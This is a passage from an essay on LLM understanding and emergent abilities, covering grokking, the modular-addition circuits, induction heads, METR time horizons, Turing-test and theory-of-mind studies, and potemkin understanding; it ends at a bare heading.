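The second part of the original claim, that nobody can predict an emergent ability from weaker models, has held up less well. Snell and colleagues worked with OpenLLaMA, a family of models whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. The copies with 3 billion weights were at or near chance on four tests. The researchers gave them further training on examples from each test, which is called fine-tuning, and found that this made the ability appear in weaker models. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They described the pattern with the formula

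$$E(D) = k (\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $D$ is the number of examples, $E$ is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are numbers fitted to the results. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gave a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which larger models acquired the ability. To see how early they could have made the forecasts, the researchers removed the strongest copies from the data and tried again. The forecasts still worked with models that had used 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times less on a test of common sense. This lead is modest, and Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had made forecasts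 from models with 1,000 times less computation, though only for abilities the weaker models already had to some degree.

Fine-tuning also makes it less clear what "absent" means. A few hundred examples were often enough to bring out an ability in a model that had performed at chance. Snell and colleagues leave open whether the model learned something new from these examples or learned how to use what it had already learned. In the second case, it would be misleading to say that the weaker model lacked the ability, just as it would be misleading to say that a student can't do long division when they only misunderstood the exam instructions.

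Other forecasters look for smoother measurements. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a collection of models trained on 25 bodies of text. Using measures based on the probability of the right answer made five benchmarks, including MMLU, more than 80% predictable from models that used 0.01% of the target model's computation. The collection was built to compare training texts, so the result is more about which text will produce the better model than about when an ability will appear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

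### A steady trend made of sudden changes

Measurements of the strongest current models show rapid but quite regular progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model completes it half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, and noted that there had been no very large jumps. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

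The rate of doubling seems fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend may not extend to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, but those measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers.

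A trend like this doesn't show that individual abilities improve smoothly. Suppose that a benchmark has $n$ tasks and a model either can or can't do each one, depending on whether its general level $z$ is above the task's threshold $\tau_i$. Its score is the share of thresholds it has passed:

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{z > \tau_i\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. If the thresholds of 100 tasks were evenly spread, each new model might solve five more tasks, and the score would rise by five points every time. The graph would be almost straight even though each task went from unsolved to solved in one step. If most of the thresholds were close together, the score would jump. That could happen when all the tasks depend on the same skill, as MMLU questions all depend on being able to answer in multiple-choice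 format.

A time horizon can hide sudden changes in the same way. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks of that length. It might succeed every time on some and never on the others, or it might have an even chance on each. Tasks of similar length can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could take a model across the first range, which would look like a leap on METR's graph.

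The arithmetic behind the five-token example applies to long tasks too. If a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a chain of about 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to about 138 steps. This is too simple, because real models can notice and correct mistakes, but it shows how a model could come to do much longer tasks by making fewer slips, without acquiring any new kind of ability.

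### What "only at higher performance levels" can mean

The claim that an ability appears only at higher performance levels is trivial unless performance is measured by something other than a test of that same ability. Du and colleagues, for example, use pretraining loss, and report that none of their models beat chance on MMLU until the loss fell to about 2.2. Such a threshold holds for one body of training text, one way of asking and one way of scoring, and a better training method may produce the same ability in a much smaller model. Reaching the threshold may not be enough either, since training runs of the same size on the same data can produce models with different abilities or different rules of grammar.

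On an ability-based account of understanding, a system has to succeed *reliably*, and someone has to decide how often that is. If understanding five-digit addition requires 30% of answers to be right, it begins just before the model gets 80% of tokens right in the earlier table. If it requires 75%, it begins just before 95%. The model improves gradually in both cases, and the boundary comes from the pass mark, just as Schaeffer and colleagues say about emergent abilities. But most of the six-layer grammar models were right every time and others were wrong every time, so almost any pass mark would divide them in the same place.

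A model-based account draws the boundary where the language model acquires the right internal structure, not at a particular score. That structure could form suddenly while the score rises slowly, or slowly while the score stays at chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

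## What changes inside a model when an ability appears

### A budget of gates

Some procedures are useless until they are complete. *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, a post on John D. Cook's mathematics blog, uses this fact to explain why an ability might appear only once a model reaches a certain size. Its example is a circuit of logic gates that adds one to a number. A simple design takes 12 gates for 7-bit numbers and 14 for 8-bit numbers, so 13 gates aren't enough for the 8-bit version. The two extra gates, one to work out the new bit and one to pass on the carry, double the range of numbers the circuit can handle.

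The post treats an LLM's weights as a similar budget, which training has to divide among a huge number of tasks. When models grow large enough, the budget has room for a complete procedure for some task, and the ability appears.

The size of the jump again depends on the scoring. Suppose the builder with 12 gates connects the eighth input bit to the eighth output. Adding one changes that bit only when the other seven are all 1, so the circuit already gets 254 of the 256 answers right. The last two gates then raise its score from 99.2% to 100%, a tiny improvement unless the job requires every answer to be right. The post also concedes that LLMs may do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of an exact circuit, in which case their accuracy would rise gradually.

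Du and colleagues trained models that acquired abilities partway through training, while their size stayed fixed. A budget can't explain that change, though it can explain why a small model lacks an ability.

### A network that memorises first

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. One network learned division modulo 97 from half the table. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

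Within 1,000 training steps, the network got almost all of its training examples right. On the other half of the table, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on that half then rose, and was close to perfect after nearly a million steps. The researchers named this delayed generalisation "grokking", after the verb "grok", which comes from a Robert Heinlein novel and means to understand something thoroughly.

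Grokking doesn't always happen. The networks never got beyond memorising the table for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, even when they trained on 95% of it. On tables where they did generalise, they took much longer with less data. On one table, when they trained on only about 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% raised the typical training time by 40–50%. Adding weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, helped a great deal.

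### One sum on five circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained it to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network turned out to place the numbers on circles and add by rotating. For 100 + 50, which is 150 and leaves 37 after subtracting 113, the method goes like this:

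1. On one circle, each number $n$ lies $14n/113$ of a turn from the start. After dropping whole turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°.
2. The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using a standard identity:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

This gives $(-0.77 \times 0.34) - (0.64 \times 0.94) = -0.86$, which is the cosine of 210.3°. A similar identity gives the sine.
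3. For each possible answer, the network rotates back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine of the remaining angle. The number 37 is at 210.3°, so the remaining angle is 0° and 37 scores 1.
4. The network does the same on four more circles, where the 14 becomes 35, 41, 42 or 52, and adds up the scores.

| Possible answer | Circle 14 | Circle 35 | Circle 41 | Circle 42 | Circle 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
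| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

One circle would not be enough. On circle 14, the numbers 37 and 45 are only about 3° apart, so their scores are nearly equal, but the other circles separate them. (The table gives every circle the same weight, which is only roughly true of the network.)

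The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Scores calculated by this method account for 95% of the variation in its outputs. The network did much worse when researchers removed any one of the five circles from the outputs, and slightly better when they removed everything except the circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found much the same method in a different kind of network, one that generates images of the answers.

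### What changed before the jump

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and look for its beginnings. They measured how well the network did using only the five circles, and how well it did on its training examples without them. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, and the changes fell into three periods:

- **Up to epoch 1,400:** the network memorised its examples and made no use of the circles.
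- **Epochs 1,400 to 9,400:** its ordinary scores hardly moved, on either old or new sums. But it did steadily worse on the old sums when the researchers took the circles away, so it was coming to rely on them.
- **Epochs 9,400 to 14,000:** weight decay cleared out the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums shot up.

The network had therefore built most of the general method before it could solve new sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers had drowned out the general method. Weight decay favoured the circles because they gave the right answers with smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised.

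This is a clear case of a gradual internal change underlying a sudden change in behaviour. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after reverse-engineering the trained network, and they could not predict when the sudden change would happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all evidence of internal warning signs is retrospective in this way.

### Sudden changes in language models

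It isn't clear how much of this applies to LLMs, which learn from far more varied data and usually see each text far fewer times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports "local grokking" in an LLM, whose generalisation improved sharply some time after it had memorised the relevant data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from small networks carry over to large-scale pretraining.

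The best-known sudden change in language models is in how they continue repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. Some work in pairs. One head labels each token with the token before it. When a token A comes up again, a head in a later layer finds the token labelled "A", which followed A earlier, and makes the model more likely to predict it next. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, this made models better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because until then "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley".

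These pairs formed after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in the same narrow window in which the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models never made this change, because the procedure takes two steps in sequence. They did make it when the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could do both steps. As with the 8-bit circuit, half of the procedure is of little use by itself. The researchers also showed that removing the heads from small models removed much of the ability. For large models, their evidence was mostly that the pairs and the ability appeared together.

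In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for the same heads in three models with about a billion active weights each. The heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training, but many of them later stopped doing this job and other heads took it over. Of all the heads that did the job early or late, only about a third did it at both stages. An ability can therefore outlast the parts that first produced it, as a functionalist would expect.

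Several recent papers describe such changes as phase transitions, like the melting of ice. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examined 19 copies of a model with 1.4 billion weights, saved at different points in training. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in what the paper calls the "working phase" rose from almost none to the vast majority. With copies that far apart, we can't tell whether the change took one step or 200. The parts of a model may also change more smoothly than the whole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue patterns and together produced a sharp transition.

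The sudden appearance of an ability may not be a sign of depth either. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tracked when certain features became detectable inside a model. Features that depended on a single word, such as positive or negative sentiment, appeared within one 1,000-step interval, while syntax, which depends on how several words fit together, developed gradually. If this pattern is general, the abilities that most resemble understanding a sentence may also develop gradually.

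### Weak and strong emergence

Outside machine learning, "emergent" usually describes how a property of a whole relates to its parts, not how suddenly it appears. A property is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts and their rules but is surprising in practice. It is *strongly emergent* if it can't be derived, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts.

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a more exact definition of weak emergence: "underivability except by simulation" (Havlík, 2025, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*). In a cellular automaton, for example, each cell on a grid changes according to a simple rule about its neighbours, and often the only way to learn what the grid will look like after 1,000 steps is to run all 1,000.

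An LLM's abilities can't be strongly emergent if they consist only in which tokens it produces. The weights, the prompt and the random numbers determine every token, so a person could in principle derive them all by hand. Consciousness is the usual candidate for strong emergence, and someone who thinks understanding requires experience might say the same of understanding. But a jump in test scores would then be evidence of understanding only if some further law connected the scores to experience.

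Havlík holds that grokking takes a network from memorising to understanding, and that nobody can deduce a network's general abilities from a description of its neurons, even in principle. The addition network is a counterexample to the second claim if he means it to cover every network, because Nanda and colleagues worked out that network's method from its weights and internal activity. They still couldn't say in advance when training would produce the method, so the timing is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, though the finished ability no longer seems to be.

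Havlík is more convincing when he objects to defining emergence by comparison with smaller models. He points out that if engineers had built only large models, nobody could have seen an ability appear as models got larger, but the models would have had the same abilities, with the same causes.

### Capability and intelligence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also want to define emergence by what happens inside the model. They give the example of water, whose flow is emergent because engineers can predict it from pressure and total mass without tracking any molecules. An LLM's ability would be emergent if the network contained something similarly compact that predicted its behaviour without reference to individual weights. An abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient. A program that is missing its last loop may do nothing until someone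 adds it, and Krakauer and colleagues deny that the resulting jump is emergent. By this standard, the budget argument explains how thresholds arise but gives no reason to call the abilities emergent.

They then distinguish emergent *capability* from emergent *intelligence*. Capability means succeeding at a task by using such a compact description. Intelligence means using compact descriptions to solve a broad range of problems, often by adapting one to a new subject, as physicists did when they applied the inverse-square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator has efficient methods for many functions but can't adapt any of them to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that LLMs showed emergent capability at best, and that nobody had shown them to have emergent intelligence.

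The addition network meets their standard for capability very clearly. Five circles replace a table of 12,769 sums, predict nearly everything the network does, and work for pairs of numbers left out of training. Nobody programmed the circles. They developed during training, which rewarded only right answers and small weights.

The network falls far short of their standard for intelligence. *A Toy Model of Universality* calls the mathematics of the circles elegant "but specific to the modular addition task". A mathematician could reuse the circles for multiplication by relabelling the numbers, because multiplication modulo a prime can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. The network can't make this connection and would have to learn multiplication from new examples.

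But a system may understand one thing without being intelligent in this sense. A person can understand how clocks work without seeing where else the idea applies. On a model-based account, the addition network, like the program EQUATION, has a structure that captures how the answer depends on the inputs. Krakauer and colleagues also count speed and low energy use as part of intelligence, but it is hard to see why a slow or wasteful system couldn't understand addition.

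One of Krakauer and colleagues' comparisons does bear on understanding. Monkeys learned a set of associations through long training, while people who received a verbal explanation formed the same pattern of brain activity within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated this in an LLM. LLMs do change what they do when a prompt explains a rule, but it is still an open question, which researchers could test, whether the explanation produces the same internal structure as training on examples.

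### From a new ability to a new mental property

Suppose that a model crosses some threshold and can do sums it couldn't do before. Concluding that it has begun to understand them takes an extra premise:

1. The model has acquired an ability that it used to lack.
2. A system that acquires this ability in this way comes to understand the subject.
3. The model has therefore come to understand the subject.

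Experiments on training can establish the first line and show what "in this way" refers to, but they can't establish the second, because it is a claim about what understanding is. The four views treat that claim differently.

People who think the right organisation is enough for understanding would say that the ability has to come from internal states that play the role of understanding. The addition network would therefore qualify once it uses the circles, but the network that had only memorised its examples would not. This doesn't settle when understanding begins, because at epoch 9,000 the circles were nearly complete but the network couldn't yet do new sums. Queloz and Beckmann require a sound mechanism that the model reliably uses and that controls its outputs. By that test, understanding would begin around the time of the jump, when the memorised answers stopped interfering.

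For those who think physical make-up matters, the premise would have to be that only something with the right physical properties could acquire the ability. They have good reason to reject this premise, because the network acquired the ability on ordinary computer hardware. Training changes the numbers a chip stores but not the kind of thing the chip is, so on this view no jump in performance can give understanding to a system that lacks it.

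Someone who thinks contact with the world matters would add the premise that a system can acquire the ability only by connecting its symbols to what they are about. The arithmetic networks show that this isn't true of every ability. Power and colleagues point out that the table for adding modulo 96 is identical to the table for multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 97, apart from the names of the symbols. Nothing inside a network that had mastered this table would determine which operation it was doing. Learning to pick out coconuts from a row of objects would be better evidence for the premise, since that requires some connection between the word and the fruit.

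De Wynter's null assumption provides no premise. Researchers who follow it could report that accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000, and that removing the circles made the network fail, but they would not add that the network had come to understand addition. They would also need another word for grokking, because "grok" means "understand".

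## What behaviour can show

To go beyond the null assumption, researchers have to decide which behaviour would be evidence of understanding. The best-known proposal is Alan Turing's, from 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

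### Passing as a 19-year-old

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, half of them as interrogator. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose the one they thought was human. The median game had only eight messages. In some games, Jones and Bergen prompted the LLM to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words.

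| Machine | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human significantly more often than they chose the real people it competed against. ELIZA was included to check that interrogators weren't guessing at random, which would have given every machine a score of about 50%.

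The result shows that people can't tell GPT-4.5 from a person in a short chat with a stranger, but it shows much less about understanding. The persona about doubled how often the model was judged human, yet the weights were the same, and an instruction to use slang presumably didn't improve the model's understanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness didn't know something an AI would know, so a machine can fail by knowing too much. Some of those who judged ELIZA to be human thought that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

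Jones and Bergen answer the charge that the models won by tricks. In each game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person, and they think tricks alone can't achieve that. But a person who describes their weekend in four words hasn't shown much understanding, so a model can seem more human than that person without showing much either. Jones and Bergen also say that the test measures humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence. They suggest longer games and expert interrogators, which would help, though Block's table of stored conversations could in principle pass a test of any fixed length.

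### Sam and the bag of popcorn

A narrower test is whether a system understands one particular thing, such as the fact that people can be wrong. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want. They often test it in children with stories about false beliefs.

LLMs have probably seen the classic stories in training, so Kosinski (2023) used 40 new tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model has to complete a sentence in which Sam tells a friend what she has found, and the right answer is "chocolate".

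A model could also get this right by always repeating the label, or by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong. Each task therefore included three stories in which Sam's belief is true, for example because she looks in the bag first. It also included versions of all four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. With two questions per story, a model had to get 16 answers right to solve one task. If it chose between the two foods at random, its chance would be

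$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = \frac{1}{65{,}536}$$

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 75% of Michal Kosinski's false-belief tasks, which test whether a model can predict what a character with a mistaken belief will think or do. This was about the same as six-year-olds had scored in earlier studies. A weaker GPT-3 model's score fell from 60% to 20% when Kosinski added stories in which the character's belief was true. He suggested that theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe, may have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

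Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to an early version of this study that didn't yet include the true-belief stories. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still put the probability that Sam believed it held chocolate at 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. An accidental double space in the prompt had changed one of the model's answers in Ullman's first draft, an error he later corrected.

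He argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred sums like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely at 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplying, because it has probably memorised the easy answers. Kosinski replied that a failure can have other causes. Children have failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was, and GPT-3.5 may not have understood transparency.

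In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by adding one hint at a time to stories about transparent containers. GPT-4 had to choose between the contents and the label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Hint added to the story | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
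| The character looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognises what it says | 27% |

Explaining transparency to GPT-4 made no difference, so Kosinski's guess seems to have been wrong for that model. It mainly had trouble with the step from looking at something to recognising it. Keller and Eisenmann attribute this to a gap in its knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs, since a model that learned from text has never seen a transparent bag.

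That reading is generous, because working out what people know from what they are looking at is a large part of theory of mind, and the hint that worked did this step for the model. Missing knowledge about containers also can't explain all of Ullman's cases. In one, Sam filled the bag with popcorn herself, so she knows what is in it even if she can't see through it. In another, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he would think the cat was in the basket.

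### How later models do

These scores all come from models that are several generations old. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because the originals might have been in the training data by then. They found that models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5, handled altered stories and reworded prompts better. They attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new way of reasoning about minds. The older models lacked that reliability, so on an ability-based account of understanding this is still progress.

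Some models can describe a person's state of mind but fail to use that description to work out what the person will do. A model might answer correctly that a shopper doesn't know the milk has gone off, then predict that she will put it back on the shelf. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but was right only 27.5% of the time on applied questions, which required it to predict or judge behaviour. The gap depends heavily on the test. On a second benchmark it was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions than on those about mental states.

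In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replaced the stories with games. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, so each does better by anticipating the other. As the employee, GPT-5 earned about as much as the human participants. It beat them at a version of rock-paper-scissors by adjusting to how many steps ahead its opponent was reasoning.

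These results are harder to explain by memorised stories, but good play doesn't always show insight into the opponent. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before each move, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. The opponent was also a computer program in every game, so the games measure the ability to anticipate choices, whether or not a mind makes them.

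Something similar may be true of the false-belief stories. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found attention heads in one model that track a mismatch between a belief and the world. The same pattern appeared for a mismatch between an old photograph and the world, which involves nobody's beliefs. The model may do other things specific to beliefs. But if a general method for spotting outdated information is enough to pass the test, passing doesn't show a special capacity for understanding minds.

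### Potemkin understanding

The gap between describing and using appears well beyond stories about minds. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins with the question of why a short exam is a good test for people. A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will both define and write haikus wrongly. Because people misunderstand in a few predictable ways, a teacher can rule out most misunderstandings with a few questions.

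To make this exact, let $f$ be someone's interpretation of a concept, which gives 1 to whatever they count as a correct definition or example and 0 to everything else. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow\ f = f^*$$

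No human who misunderstands the concept gets all the keystone questions right. An LLM may interpret the concept in a way that no human does, so it can get them all right and still misunderstand. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

The main example is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly but used words that didn't rhyme when it had to write text that followed the scheme. When asked about the result, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and notice the failure would normally have picked another word.

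The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, their failure rates were as follows:

- 0.55 when deciding whether something was an example of the concept. On this scale 1 means no better than guessing, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time.
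- 40% when writing an example that met certain conditions.
- 40% when editing something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models were consistent. They asked a model for an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the concept applied to what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a second check, in which models wrote new questions related to ones they had got right, answered them and graded the answers. In one case Claude 3.5 correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer.

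The study gives good evidence that a correct definition tells us less about an LLM than about a person. How much less is uncertain, because the researchers use examples, rather than scores from a human comparison group, to defend their claim that people wouldn't make such mistakes. Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable. For instance, a majority vote of three psychologists decided whether a Reddit post showed "naive cynicism".

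The definition is also very strict, since a single wrong answer means that $f$ differs from $f^*$. By that standard few people understand the sunk cost fallacy, and many who can define it still sit through bad films because they paid for the ticket. The models handled most of the examples correctly, which seems closer to partial or unreliable understanding than to a mere appearance of understanding.

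### Unfamiliar games and a new proof

The models in the potemkin study date from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since succeeded at much harder tasks. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3*, a collection of simple games without instructions, in which players have to discover what their moves do and what counts as winning. People could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

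Even the lower score shows that LLMs can work out unfamiliar rules by trying things. It is also hard to explain as recall of stored answers, because the right move depends on what the player has already done. The 30-point gap between the two setups leaves open how much of the success is due to the model. The adapted setup may only have removed an obstacle by making earlier moves easier to track, but if it included hints about strategy, some of the understanding came from its designers. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games after March, which would make the test games less unfamiliar.

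The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is stronger evidence against memorisation, because there was no earlier proof to memorise. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. According to the conjecture, no efficient method can always distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP). This implies, for example, that no efficient method for dividing people into two groups can guarantee separating more than about 88% as many pairs of enemies as the best possible division would. A known method always achieves at least that level.

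In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of a conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

The AI could not have found the proof by blind search, even if, as a sceptic could reply, it made a great many attempts before one passed. With only ten options at each of 100 steps, there are $10^{100}$ possible sequences, so something had to steer the search towards promising steps. The sceptic can call this a heuristic, but it must have captured a good deal of the mathematics to be useful. On an ability-based account, it is hard to deny that the system understands something about this kind of problem. On a model-based account, the proof is good evidence but not conclusive, since it doesn't show how the system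 found it.

Neither success shows how far the understanding extends. We would expect a person who could prove the conjecture to know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, yet Claude Fable 5 chose walking there in one of Opper's polls the same year. The successes also don't bear on whether these systems have experiences, or on whether the word "coconut" means anything to them.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

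A result is good evidence of understanding if a system without it would probably have got a different result. Bayes' theorem makes this precise. If $U$ means that the system understands and $R$ is the result, then

$$\frac{P(U \mid R)}{P(\text{not } U \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid U)}{P(R \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

Suppose a system that understands would get a certain question right 95% of the time, and one that has memorised similar questions would get it right 90% of the time. A right answer multiplies the odds that the system understands by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Now suppose a small change to the question, such as making the bag transparent in a test about what someone believes is inside it, cuts the memoriser's chance to 5% and leaves the other system's at 95%. A right answer then multiplies the odds by 19, so one changed question can be a better test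 than dozens of ordinary ones.

A model may pass a test by using a shortcut, which weakens the evidence for understanding just as memorisation does, and it may fail only because it is cautious. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports both problems in a test of recognising faux pas, in which a speaker offends someone without realising it. LLaMA2 beat the human participants and GPT-4 did poorly. Follow-up questions suggested that LLaMA2 might simply tend to answer that people don't know things, which is correct in a faux pas. GPT-4 could make the inference but tended not to commit to a conclusion. The scores were therefore misleading about which model was better at recognising a faux pas.

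A model may also fail because it couldn't do enough computation before answering. An LLM does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so if it has to answer at once, it does no more work on a hard question than on an easy one. This qualifies Ullman's multiplication example, because most people who know long multiplication would also fail at 213 × 261 if they had to reply within a second, but would get 55,593 with pencil and paper. Ullman measured which word GPT-3.5 would give straight after the story, while de Haan and colleagues' reasoning models could work through the story first.

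Judging LLMs by standards made for people is another source of error. Queloz and Beckmann point out that someone who can explain a thing can usually also use it and predict what it will do, so we treat evidence of one ability as evidence of the others. An LLM may have one of these abilities without the others. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) describe a tendency to overlook such differences as anthropocentric bias. This bias can lead us to overrate a model after a good exam result or underrate it after a silly mistake.

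But if a defender of LLMs explains away every failure as a sign of a different kind of mind, no result could count against understanding. The defence is more convincing when it comes with a prediction that could fail. Pi and colleagues, for example, could have found that their hints made no difference.

### A model in character

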